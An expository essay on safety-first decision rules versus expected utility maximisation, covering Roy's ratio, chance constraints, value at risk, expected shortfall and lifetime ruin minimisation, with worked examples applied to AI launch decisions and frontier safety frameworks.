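# Minimising the chance of catastrophe instead of maximising expected utility: safety-first rules and AI deployment

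## Two rules for choosing under risk

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The decision-maker gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, averages those numbers for each action, weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average. Under a safety-first rule, the decision-maker instead settles which outcomes count as a disaster and then takes the action least likely to end in one, whatever else the other actions offer. The rule comes from investment theory, where the disaster is usually bankruptcy. It has an obvious appeal for decisions about advanced artificial intelligence, where a bad enough mistake might be impossible to undo.

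### Expected utility and risk aversion

The utility of an outcome is a number measuring how strongly the decision-maker prefers it. For an action A, the expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the decision-maker takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker and an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Taking it therefore has expected utility 5, against 4 for leaving it. Now change the three utilities from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8. The outcomes keep their order, yet leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. The distances between utilities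 matter as well as the ranking, so it is not enough to agree that a catastrophe is the worst outcome. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is than the rest.

The best-known argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Two of the axioms require preferences to cover every pair of gambles and to contain no cycles. The independence axiom requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. The continuity axiom matters most for disasters. It requires that, for any good, middling and terrible outcomes, there is some probability at which a gamble between the good and the terrible is exactly as attractive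 as the middling one for sure. This implies that a small enough risk of the terrible outcome is worth taking to get the good outcome instead of the middling one.

Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli made this point in a 1738 paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). A ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing may be worth 9,000 ducats to a rich man but less to a pauper, because each further ducat adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before. A utility function with this property is concave, meaning that its graph gets flatter as it rises. Risk aversion, in the usual sense, is a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average payout. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains that an expected-utility maximiser who is risk-averse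 about money must have a concave utility function.

Economists measure risk aversion in two ways. Absolute risk aversion is −u″(w)/u′(w), where w is wealth, u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Relative risk aversion is absolute risk aversion multiplied by w. *Risk Aversion* (Toda, 2017) derives both measures from the amount a person would give up to avoid a small gamble. Holding one or the other constant produces the two utility functions that recur throughout the literature.

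Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) means that willingness to gamble a given sum is the same at every wealth level. Its utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

with a larger α for a more cautious person. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $40 for sure beats an even chance of $100 or nothing, and it does so for a pauper and a millionaire alike.

Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) means that willingness to gamble a given share of wealth is the same at every wealth level:

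u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log w when γ = 1

Whatever their income, a person with γ = 2 would accept an even chance of losing 10% of their lifetime income only if the other outcome was a gain of at least 12.5%, and a person with γ = 5 would want a gain of about 20%. Toda thinks most people have a γ between 2 and 5.

A utility function is bounded if it always stays between two finite numbers. The usual argument for a bound comes from the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The average payout is infinite. A concave function can make the game's expected utility finite when the prizes are money, but not when they are units of utility, and some philosophers conclude that utility must have a ceiling. The CARA function has a ceiling of 1. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have roughly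 CARA preferences, and shows that when α = 0.01, a 51% chance of $394 is slightly better than a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

With a CRRA function, by contrast, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero if γ is 1 or more, so any chance of ending with nothing outweighs every possible gain. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore be extremely averse to disaster, depending on the utility function.

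### The safety-first rule and the probability limit

A safety-first rule begins with a threshold s, the outcome level at or below which a result counts as a disaster. If W is the uncertain outcome, the rule is to choose the action that minimises

P(W ≤ s)

A safety-first rule ranks actions only by how likely their results are to fall below the threshold. How far a result lands above or below the threshold makes no difference, so a result just below it counts the same as total loss.

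A close relative is the probability limit, or chance constraint. Here the decision-maker fixes a cap p on the probability of disaster and pursues some other goal within it, typically the highest average:

maximise E(W), subject to P(W ≤ s) ≤ p

*Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) analyses this version for investors. The threshold is a "survival" level of wealth, below which the investor would have to drastically change how they live or do business. If several portfolios tie for the highest average, the investor chooses the one with the lowest chance of ruin.

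An example with made-up numbers shows how the two rules differ. A developer must decide when, if ever, to launch a powerful AI system. The value of a catastrophe and the threshold are both 0.

| Option | Value without catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 5% | 95 |
| Launch after a delay | 90 | 2% | 88.2 |
| Never launch | 50 | 0% | 50 |

Maximising expected value, which is expected utility with utility equal to value, favours launching now. The safety-first rule favours never launching, the only option with a zero in the third column. A 3% limit rules out launching now, and the delay beats never launching by 88.2 to 50. The three rules lead to three different decisions, even though the developer's beliefs about the system are the same in each case.

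The safety-first answer depends heavily on the assumption that never launching carries no chance of catastrophe. A world without the new system still faces pandemics, wars and other people's AI systems. Suppose these dangers give never launching a 4% chance of catastrophe. Its expected value drops only from 50 to 48, so the ranking by expected value stays the same. But the safety-first rule now favours launching after a delay, which has a 2% chance of catastrophe. The developer switches from never launching to launching even though the risks and benefits of both launch options are unchanged.

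The switch depends on treating the 5% and 2% in the other two rows as the total risks from every source after a launch. This would be right if the new system protected people against most of the other dangers. If instead the background 4% stays in place and is independent of the launch, the totals become 8.8% for launching now, 5.9% for the delay and 4% for never launching, and the safety-first rule again favours never launching. The 3% limit then rules out all three options and gives no guidance. Arzac's own numerical example has the same feature, since no mix of its two assets brings the chance of ruin below 35%. Anyone who applies either rule to AI therefore needs to estimate how dangerous the world is without the launch and how far the launch would change that.

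### From insurance and investment to AI

By 1930 the Swedish mathematicians Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér had developed a theory of ruin, the chance that claims exhaust an insurance company's reserves. The British economist A. D. Roy brought this concern with disaster into portfolio choice in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (Econometrica, 1952). Harry Markowitz published his own theory of portfolio choice in the same year. Both theories explain why investors spread their money over several assets, but a *Comment* (2009) on the safety-first literature stresses that their aims are far apart, because Markowitz's investor maximises expected utility, while Roy's wants to survive economically and minimises the probability of disaster. Roy's investor still pays some attention to returns. In the formulation in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous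 Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012), expected final wealth must also be no lower than the disaster level.

With AI, such a rule is attractive largely because the possible loss is so large and permanent. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. Conventional risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity look infinite. Infinite losses violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, and if a catastrophe had a utility of minus infinity, a 5% chance and a 2% chance of it would have the same expected utility. The safety-first rule would still favour the 2% chance. Deep uncertainty is another reason for adopting the rule. *Strategic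 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Martin Weitzman and by Christian Gollier and colleagues for the view that aggressive precaution is justified when nobody knows much about the catastrophic outcomes, because the usual expected-utility calculations break down.

Neither argument is conclusive. If the utility function has a lower bound, the loss from a catastrophe is finite and expected utility can rank the options again. Deep uncertainty also makes it hard to estimate the probability of disaster, which a safety-first rule requires.

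AI developers do not yet follow either rule in a pure form. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks that name capabilities at which they would add safeguards or pause deployment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes these criteria as largely qualitative or capability-based, so most of them put no number on the chance of disaster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how much risk to accept as one of the field's unresolved problems. xAI's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, contains elements of both rules. The company may shut a system down if running it would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophic event", where "unjustifiably" leaves room to weigh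 benefits against the added risk. The framework also allows that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified.

### How far apart the rules are

The launch example has so far compared the safety-first rule only with the choice of a risk-neutral developer, which makes the rule look like a sharp break with expected utility. If the developer instead has a CARA utility function over the same values, and never launching still carries zero risk, the expected utilities are as follows.

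| α | Launch now | Launch after a delay | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.601 | 0.582 | 0.393 |
| 0.05 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.918 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.993 |

The mildly cautious developer launches now, the more cautious one waits, and the most cautious never launches. Risk aversion alone reproduces all three decisions. It also reproduces the reversal. If never launching carries the 4% background risk, the developer with α = 0.1 switches to the delay, as a developer following the safety-first rule does. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell which rule the developer had used.

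The difference shows when the risks get small. Suppose better safety work reduces the risk of the delayed launch, while the risk of never launching stays at zero. The developer with α = 0.1 launches once the risk falls below about 0.66%. Under the safety-first rule, the developer does not launch even at a risk of one in a billion, because zero is still lower. The probability limit is also rigid at its edge. With a 3% limit, a delayed launch is the best choice at 2.9% risk but forbidden at 3.1%, where the developer never launches and gives up more than a third of the expected value. Arzac shows that this conflicts with the axioms of expected utility. With a fixed limit, no gain in average wealth can make up for even a slight increase in the chance of ruin, so no utility function can represent the investor's preferences. Paul Samuelson reached the related conclusion in *Risk and Uncertainty*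 that an expected-utility maximiser cannot in general also maximise the probability of some gain.

It is debatable whether that rigidity is a virtue. A developer under commercial pressure can always find a benefit large enough to justify a little more danger, and a rule that forbids the trade removes the temptation. But the safety-first rule can also require giving up enormous benefits for a reduction in risk too small to measure, and if inaction is also dangerous, it may lead to the same launch that a cautious expected-utility maximiser would choose.

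Safety-first rules raise two questions. The first is whether they prescribe different risk-taking from expected utility when the utility function assigns a large loss to disaster. The second is whether, where they do differ, following them makes a catastrophe less likely in the end. Even a rule that minimises the chance of disaster by definition may not do so, because it minimises that chance only for the current decision, and a developer or an investor usually has many more decisions to make.

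## One decision: keeping the chance of disaster low

To minimise the probability of disaster, an investor has to know that probability. Roy assumed that investors can usually estimate a portfolio's average return and how widely its returns spread around that average, but not the whole distribution. His 1952 paper built a rule from those two numbers.

### Roy's ratio

Let m be the mean of final wealth W, let σ be its standard deviation, and let the threshold s lie below m. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any quantity with a finite variance can stray far from its mean:

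P(|W − m| ≥ k) ≤ σ²/k²

Wealth at or below s is at least m − s away from the mean. Putting k = m − s therefore gives

P(W ≤ s) ≤ σ²/(m − s)²

Roy's investor does not know the left-hand side but can make the right-hand side as small as possible, by choosing the portfolio with the highest value of

(m − s)/σ

This ratio is the number of standard deviations between the average result and disaster. If s is the return on a riskless asset, the ratio is the same as the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance.

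When W is normally distributed, the ratio also gives the exact chance of disaster, Φ(−(m − s)/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose option A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and option B has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Threshold | Option | Ratio | Chebyshev bound | Chance of disaster if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
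| 0 | A | 2.5 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0 | B | 3.33 | 9% | 0.04% |
| 4 | A | 1.5 | 44% | 6.7% |
| 4 | B | 0.67 | none (above 100%) | 25% |

The rule selects B when the threshold is 0 and A when it is 4. The choice switches at a threshold of 2, where both options have a 2.3% chance of disaster. B's results cluster around 5, so B protects the investor well against losing everything but is more likely than A to fall below 4. A higher threshold therefore leads the investor to the option with the wider spread. At a threshold of 12, above both means, A has a 31% chance of success and B has almost none. An option with A's mean and twice its standard deviation would have a 40% chance. For the same reason, an investor whose wealth is already low may gamble. A government that counted anything short of technological leadership as a disaster could use the rule to justify a reckless launch.

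The ratio can also be misleading when returns are far from normal. Suppose option C pays 10.1 with a probability of 99% and nothing otherwise. Its mean is almost 10 and its standard deviation about 1, so with a threshold of 0 its ratio is 9.95, far better than A's or B's. Yet its chance of disaster is 1%, which is higher than theirs. Chebyshev's inequality still holds, with a bound of 1.01%, but the formula for normal returns gives a chance far below one in a billion. The returns from a technology that usually works but occasionally destroys everything are more like C's than A's or B's.

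*Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) extends Roy's criterion beyond the mean and variance of returns to their asymmetry. Pav finds that whether a safety-first investor prefers positive skew, which means a long tail of gains instead of losses, depends on the length of the investment, the expected return and the rate of return that counts as disastrous.

Knowing more about the bad outcomes makes a tighter bound on the chance of disaster possible. Atwood, Watts and Helmers (1985), in *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics*, choose a reference level t above the disaster threshold s and calculate the average shortfall below t, counting results above t as zero shortfall. The chance of disaster cannot exceed that average divided by t − s. For option A, with s = 0 and t = 2, the average shortfall is 0.034, so the bound is 1.7%. The true chance is 0.6%, and Chebyshev's bound is 16%. With a tighter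 bound, a decision-maker rejects fewer good options, but Atwood and colleagues warn that there is also less protection if the data are wrong.

### Three variants

In the 1950s, Lester Telser proposed the usual form of the probability limit, which selects the option with the highest mean among those whose chance of disaster is at most p. With a threshold of 0 and a 1% cap, both A and B qualify, and the rule selects A because its mean is higher. Lowering the cap to 0.5% leaves only B. With a threshold of 4 and a 5% cap, neither qualifies, so the rule gives no answer.

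In 1963 Shinji Kataoka fixed only the probability, p, and let the threshold vary. The investor chooses the portfolio with the highest wealth threshold, provided the probability of falling below it is no more than p. If returns are normally distributed, this means maximising m − zσ, where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of p in the lower tail. At p = 5%, z is 1.645, so A scores 3.4 and B scores 2.5. At p = 0.1%, z is 3.09, and B scores higher, with 0.4 against −2.4 for A.

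In 1977, Enrique Arzac and Vijay Bawa extended Telser's rule to cases where no portfolio satisfies the cap. If some portfolios satisfy it, the investor takes the one with the highest average return. If none does, the investor minimises the chance of disaster, as Roy proposed. This rule is lexicographic, meaning that average return matters only when portfolios tie on the chance of disaster, and all portfolios within the cap count as tied. *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) argues that a rule of this type describes how poor farmers decide more realistically than expected utility does.

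The cost of a probability limit depends on the threshold. Atwood and colleagues modelled a farm with six possible activities and ten observations of what each one earned. With no limit, the best plan had an average income of $161,088. Allowing at most a 10% chance of earning less than $90,000 reduced the average by less than 1%. Raising the threshold to $95,000 reduced it by more than 4%. Limits of 0%, 5% and 10% all produced the same plan, because each observation had a probability of 10% and the method could not make finer distinctions.

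### A utility function with a step

Roy's aim of minimising the chance of disaster is compatible with expected utility. Give every outcome at or below the threshold a utility of 0 and every outcome above it a utility of 1. The expected utility of an action is then

0 × P(W ≤ s) + 1 × P(W > s) = 1 − P(W ≤ s)

and the action that maximises it is the one that minimises the chance of disaster. This is the sense in which Levy and Sarnat (1972), in *Safety First*, call the rule an expected-utility principle. It satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

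The utility function is odd because it is flat everywhere except at the threshold. In the launch example, a developer with this function sees no difference between an outcome worth 50 and one worth 100, and so refuses even a tiny risk. If a riskless asset pays more than the threshold, Roy's investor can put everything into it and reduce the chance of disaster to zero, whereas an investor who maximises expected utility with a smooth utility function always puts at least a little into a risky asset with a higher average return. Atwood and colleagues cite a related result by David Pyle and Stephen Turnovsky that, for normally distributed returns, a suitable expected-utility model can reproduce safety-first choices if investors cannot borrow or lend without risk, but not if they can.

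The equivalence holds for the probability of disaster but not for Roy's ratio. With a threshold of 0, the ratio is 21 for an even chance of 10 or 11, but only about 1.2 for an even chance of 10 or 100, because the larger prize increases the standard deviation. The ratio therefore ranks the better gamble lower, which no utility function that rises with wealth could do.

The three variants depart further from expected utility. The conflict Arzac found between a fixed cap and the axioms involves both independence and continuity. The launch example shows how independence fails. Launching now gives a 95% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 0, while never launching gives 50 for certain. Under a 3% cap, the developer never launches. Suppose a coin toss comes first. Heads gives the developer 60 for certain, and tails leads to whichever option the developer has chosen. The coin halves the risk of launching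 to 2.5%, which is within the cap, so the developer now prefers launching, by an average of 77.5 to 55. This reversal violates independence, because the coin adds the same 50% chance of 60 to both options. Kataoka's rule and Arzac and Bawa's rule produce the same kind of reversal.

Continuity fails at the cap, where the best option becomes a forbidden one. The axiom requires some probability at which a gamble between 100 and 0 is exactly as attractive as a sure 50, but no such probability exists.

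An investor who cares only about average wealth and the chance of disaster can still obey the axioms. Arzac uses a theorem of Markowitz's to show that such an investor must maximise

E(W) − L × P(W ≤ s)

where L is a fixed penalty for disaster. The utility function is a straight line that drops by L at the threshold. Every percentage point of risk then has the same price, whatever the level of risk. In the launch example, the developer launches now if L is below about 227, waits if L lies between 227 and 1,910, and never launches if it is higher.

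Arzac gives an example in which a cap on the chance of ruin selects a portfolio that isn't best for any value of the penalty L. Three portfolios have a 35%, 55% and 75% chance of ruin, with average wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. A 60% cap selects the middle one. But tossing a coin to choose between the other two would also give a 55% chance of ruin, with a higher average wealth of 1.005, so at least one of them must beat the middle portfolio whatever the value of L. If returns are normally distributed and their means are above the threshold, every portfolio that a cap selects is best for some value of L.

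### Do people choose this way?

A cap on the chance of disaster is hard to defend on grounds of consistency, but people may still give that chance more weight than standard theories predict. *The safety first expected utility model* (Levy and Levy, 2009) tested this with choices between gambles. *Do people care about loss probabilities?* (Zeisberger, 2022) reports that these experiments used real stakes of up to $1,500 and that the participants included mutual fund managers and financial analysts.

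The most informative tests of this kind use choices where safety first and risk aversion favour different options. In an invented example, one gamble offers an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 11, and a second offers a 10% chance of losing 58 and a 90% chance of gaining 12. Both have an average of 5. Every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser likes the first gamble at least as much as the second, because its results are less spread out. Someone who wants only to avoid a loss takes the second, because it loses 10% of the time instead of 50%. Kotsakou (2017), in *The Role of Safety First Risk Preferences in Grain Marketing*, used five pairs of gambles with equal averages to detect a safety-first preference, and two further tasks to measure its weight.

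Levy and Levy found that people made choices that contradicted both risk aversion and prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, in which losses weigh more heavily than gains. Safety first alone could not explain the choices either. Levy and Levy proposed that people maximise a weighted average of expected utility and the probability of avoiding disaster, and estimated the weights from their experiments.

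Zeisberger's own first experiment, with 141 students, used two simpler gambles, each with four equally likely results in euros.

| Results | Chance of a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|
| −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 25% | 2.13 |
| −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 75% | 3.63 |

The gamble with more frequent losses has a higher average, a smaller worst loss, a slightly lower variance and a higher value under prospect theory with its usual parameters. Yet participants in several experiments tended to prefer options that lost less often. Kotsakou found a similar pattern in a simulated grain market, where people with strong safety-first preferences sold more of their crop immediately after harvest. *Safety first, loss probability, and the cross section of expected stock returns*, by Cao, Rieger and Zhao, found that the American stocks most likely to lose money had risk-adjusted returns more than 0.57% a month higher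 than the stocks least likely to, which suggests that investors demand compensation for a high chance of loss.

By contrast, *No aspiration to win?* (Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, 2015) reported two experiments designed to detect a jump in utility at zero and found no support for one. Moshe Levy had also co-written the 2009 study. Zeisberger notes that the 2015 experiments asked participants to put a sure value on each gamble instead of choosing between two, so the effect may depend on how the question is asked. It may also depend on complexity, since people facing many numbers may just count the losses.

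Even if the effect is real, it does not show that people reject expected utility. *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility* (Diecidue and Van De Ven, 2008) proves that adding the overall probabilities of success and failure to expected utility is equivalent to using a utility function with a jump. Levy and Levy's weighted average therefore describes someone much like Arzac's investor, who intensely dislikes disaster but will accept a slightly higher chance of it in exchange for a large enough gain.

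### How bad is the disaster?

Suppose a disaster is any accident that kills at least a thousand people. One policy carries a 1% chance of killing a million people and another a 1.1% chance of killing a thousand. Minimising the probability of disaster means choosing the policy that could kill a million, even though its expected number of deaths is 10,000 and the alternative's is 11. Arzac's penalty avoids this result if the utility function also counts the number of deaths and the penalty is not enormous. A pure safety-first rule can avoid it only with a different threshold, and choosing that threshold is partly a moral question.

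A portfolio's value at risk is the loss it has a chosen probability of exceeding over a given period. If a portfolio worth 100 has a one-year value at risk of 10 at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of ending the year below 90. A ceiling on value at risk is therefore a probability limit, and Kataoka's investor minimises value at risk. From 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let large banks use the measure to calculate the capital they must hold against market losses.

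Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) works out how an expected-utility maximiser would invest under such a limit. The investor can buy protection against any state of the market. Protection against the worst states costs the most relative to their probability, because money is scarcest then. The limit restricts only the probability that wealth ends below a floor, so the investor insures the moderately bad states, keeping wealth exactly at the floor, and leaves the worst ones uninsured, up to the full probability that the limit allows. Paying for this insurance leaves less money in every other state, including the worst ones.

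A three-state example with invented prices shows the effect. The investor starts with 100, has logarithmic utility and faces a floor of 90. Each state's price is what it costs today to receive 1 in that state and nothing in the others.

| State | Probability | Price | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with a 5% probability limit | Wealth with an expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 0.64 | 125 | 117.3 | 117.3 |
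| Poor | 15% | 0.225 | 66.7 | 90 | 83.1 |
| Terrible | 5% | 0.135 | 37.0 | 34.7 | 46.2 |

The probability limit reduces the chance of ending below 90 from 20% to 5%, as intended. It also makes the terrible state slightly worse than it would be without the limit.

Basak and Shapiro proved that this happens generally in their model. In the cases they calculated, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger than those of an unconstrained investor. They also found a more troubling effect: when the market has fallen and it is still uncertain whether the investor will finish above the floor, the investor may hold more shares than an unconstrained one would, hoping to get back above it. If many investors follow such limits, share prices become more volatile just when the market is down.

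Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected loss below the floor, valued at today's prices, instead of the probability of falling below it. The last column of the table applies this limit, set so that the permitted shortfalls have the same total value, about 7.5, as those under the probability limit. The investor now spends some of the insurance money on the terrible state and ends there with 46.2. In many of their more realistic cases, worst-state losses under a probability limit were two to ten times those under an expected-loss limit. The gap nearly vanished for more risk-averse investors with a three-month horizon, who already protected themselves against the worst states.

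Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is a closely related measure that averages the results in the worst p of cases, whereas value at risk is only the threshold where those cases begin. At the 5% level, option A is safer than option B by Kataoka's rule, with 3.4 against 2.5, but B is safer by expected shortfall, with 1.9 against 1.7. Using expected shortfall also corrects the choice between the two policies, since average deaths in the worst 5% of cases are 200,000 under one and 220 under the other.

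*Mean-variance Portfolio selection with 'at-risk' constraints and discrete distributions* (Alexander, Baptista and Yan, 2007) gives an example in which replacing a value-at-risk limit with an expected-shortfall limit barely changes the portfolio's value at risk but notably reduces its expected shortfall. The harm from a probability limit also depends on how markets move. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed for sudden jumps in prices, their investor moved closer to insuring every state, which eased the problem that Basak and Shapiro identified.

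Expected shortfall also handles combined risks better than value at risk does. Suppose two independent projects each have a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 5% level, each has a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so together they have a value at risk of 100. Two projects can therefore pass a value-at-risk test separately and fail it together. *Decision-making under risk* (Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi, 2023) lists the four properties of a coherent risk measure, one of which is that combining two positions never produces more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Expected shortfall has all four. The paper also gives axioms under which minimising a coherent risk measure is the same as maximising the lowest expected value across a set of probability estimates, which suits someone unsure which estimate to trust.

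Limiting the expected loss can make a shortfall more likely, as the three-state example shows. Under the expected-loss limit, the investor still has a 20% chance of ending below 90, four times the chance under the probability limit. If any fall below the floor means bankruptcy, the size of the shortfall doesn't matter and the probability limit is the better choice. The same holds for AI if extinction is the only outcome below the threshold, because all outcomes below it are then equally bad. If the threshold also covers disasters that humanity could survive, a developer who limits only the probability of disaster may accept a risk of the worst disasters in order to avoid the mildest.

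## Many decisions: how an investor minimises the chance of ruin

A small risk adds up when someone takes it many times. An investor who keeps the chance of ruin at 2% a year has about a 40% chance of ruin over 25 years, if the years are independent. Applying a rule for single decisions every year also ignores how this year's result changes next year's options. To minimise the chance of ruin over a lifetime, the investor needs a plan for how much risk to take at every level of wealth she might reach.

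Young (2004), in *Optimal Investment Strategy to Minimize the Probability of Lifetime Ruin*, found the investment strategy that minimises a person's chance of outliving her money. The problem matters to retirees who live on savings instead of a guaranteed pension. The strategy is also a clear example of what a safety-first rule recommends when decisions repeat, and it is not always cautious.

### The problem and its solution

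The investor has wealth w and spends a constant amount c per year. She can hold a riskless asset that returns r and a risky asset with volatility σ and a higher average return μ. The risky asset's price fluctuates randomly but never jumps. She can adjust her holdings at any moment and borrow without limit at the riskless rate. Her hazard rate of death is a constant λ, so she can expect to live another 1/λ years at any age. She is ruined if her wealth falls to a threshold s before she dies.

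The safe level is c/r. With that much money in the riskless asset, the interest pays for all her spending, so she can never be ruined. Below that level, she has to choose the amount π to put in the risky asset.

Let ψ(w) be the lowest chance of ruin she can achieve from wealth w, with ψ′ its slope and ψ″ the rate at which the slope changes. It satisfies

λψ = (rw − c)ψ′ + min over π of [(μ − r)πψ′ + ½σ²π²ψ″]

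The equation balances everything that can change the chance of ruin in the next instant. The left-hand side is the effect of death, which ends the danger at rate λ. The first term on the right is the effect of spending more than the interest brings in, which drains her wealth and makes ruin more likely. The bracket contains the two effects of the risky asset. Its higher average return makes ruin less likely, while its volatility makes ruin more likely, because losing a dollar raises the chance of ruin by more than gaining a dollar lowers it. The investor chooses π to get the best balance of the two:

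π = −((μ − r)/σ²) × ψ′/ψ″

Bayraktar and Young, in *Minimizing the Lifetime Shortfall or Shortfall at Death*, give the solution for any wealth between the threshold and the safe level:

ψ(w) = ((c − rw)/(c − rs))^p

π(w) = ((μ − r)/σ²) × (c/r − w)/(p − 1)

where

p = [(r + λ + δ) + √((r + λ + δ)² − 4rλ)] / 2r and δ = ½((μ − r)/σ)²

Substituting this ψ into the equation reduces it to λ = rp − δp/(p − 1), and p is the larger of the two solutions. The amount she puts at risk is a fixed multiple of c/r − w, the gap between her wealth and the safe level, so she takes more risk as she gets poorer.

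### A worked example

Bayraktar and Young illustrate their results with a riskless return of 2%, an average risky return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, all after inflation. The hazard rate is 4%, so the investor expects to live another 25 years, and she spends 1 per year. If ruin means having nothing left, the safe level is 50, p is about 3.41, and her risky holding is 0.414 × (50 − w).

| Wealth | Risky holding | Holding as a share of wealth | Chance of ruin | Chance of ruin with no risky asset |
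|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6 | 373% | 70% | 81% |
| 10 | 16.6 | 166% | 47% | 64% |
| 25 | 10.4 | 41% | 9% | 25% |
| 40 | 4.1 | 10% | 0.4% | 4% |

With a wealth of 10, she should borrow 6.6 and invest it, along with everything she owns, in the risky asset. This gives her a 47% chance of ruin. If she held only the riskless asset, the chance would be 64%, because her money would run out after about 11 years and she has a 64% chance of living that long. With a wealth of 40, the riskless asset alone would support her for about 80 years and leave a 4% chance of ruin, which a small risky holding reduces to 0.4%.

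As her wealth approaches the safe level of 50, she cuts her risky holding in proportion to the remaining gap, so she never reaches it. In this model, she avoids ruin only if she dies first. Sid Browne had earlier found that an investor who wants to maximise the chance of reaching the safe level before going broke has no best strategy.

An expected-utility maximiser with a CRRA utility function, facing the same two assets but free to choose her own spending, holds a fixed share of her wealth in the risky asset. With these returns, that share is 1/γ. If γ is 2, she holds 5 in the risky asset when her wealth is 10 and 20 when it is 40. The ruin minimiser holds more than three times as much as she does when wealth is 10 and about a fifth as much when it is 40. The ruin minimiser is therefore bolder than the utility maximiser when nearly ruined and more cautious when nearly safe. A developer might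 behave similarly if waiting were itself dangerous.

### Changing what counts as ruin

As the investor's wealth approaches zero, her risky holding approaches 20.7, almost all of it borrowed. Bayraktar and Young doubted that many poor people would do this or that any credible financial adviser would suggest it. They suspected that this result came from the definition of ruin, which treats a small debt and an enormous one alike, and they tried several alternatives.

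The simplest change is to move the threshold, which alters the chance of ruin but not the strategy. This is why s does not appear in the formula for π. For example, if her wealth is 10, the threshold could be 5 or 0. Prices never jump, so her wealth cannot fall to 0 without passing through 5. The hazard rate is constant, so her life expectancy when she reaches 5 is the same as it was at 10. The chance of falling from 10 to 0 is therefore the chance of falling from 10 to 5 (67%) multiplied by the chance of falling from 5 to 0 (70%). What she does above 5 affects only the first number, so the holding that minimises it also minimises the product.

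Two investors who set different thresholds for ruin will therefore hold the same portfolio, as long as both are still above their thresholds. In Roy's single decision, by contrast, raising the threshold from 0 to 4 switched the choice from option B to option A.

The result can fail if the threshold moves. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Drawdown under Constant Consumption* (2015) considers an investor who wants to avoid falling to a given fraction of her peak wealth so far. If that peak was at or above the safe level and she is now below it, she invests exactly as a ruin minimiser would. But if her peak is below a certain critical level, she invests so that her wealth never exceeds that peak, because a new one would raise the threshold too far for someone with her fixed spending.

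A second change is to penalise the depth of the shortfall. The investor now minimises her expected largest lifetime shortfall below the threshold, which is zero if she never falls below it. Bayraktar and Young expected this to discourage borrowing and were surprised to find that the best strategy was the same as for minimising the chance of ruin. In *Correspondence between Lifetime Minimum Wealth and Utility of Consumption*, Bayraktar and Young (2006) proved that this strategy is also best for any penalty that depends only on her lowest lifetime wealth and never shrinks as that wealth falls.

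The proof builds the penalty out of steps, with one fine for reaching 0, another for reaching −1, and so on. The expected total is the sum of each fine multiplied by the chance of reaching its threshold. The same strategy minimises that chance for every threshold, so it also minimises the total. Smaller and smaller steps can approximate any penalty of this kind.

In the worked example, an investor starts with 10 and can keep borrowing after her money runs out. The gamble that makes debt less likely also reduces her expected worst debt to 9.7, compared with 32 if there were no risky asset.

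Basak and Shapiro's investor makes a single decision and has to balance the chance of a disaster against its severity. Young's investor does not face this conflict, because she can trade continuously in a market without jumps and so passes through every mild shortfall before reaching a severe one. The argument would fail if a catastrophe could arrive in a single step.

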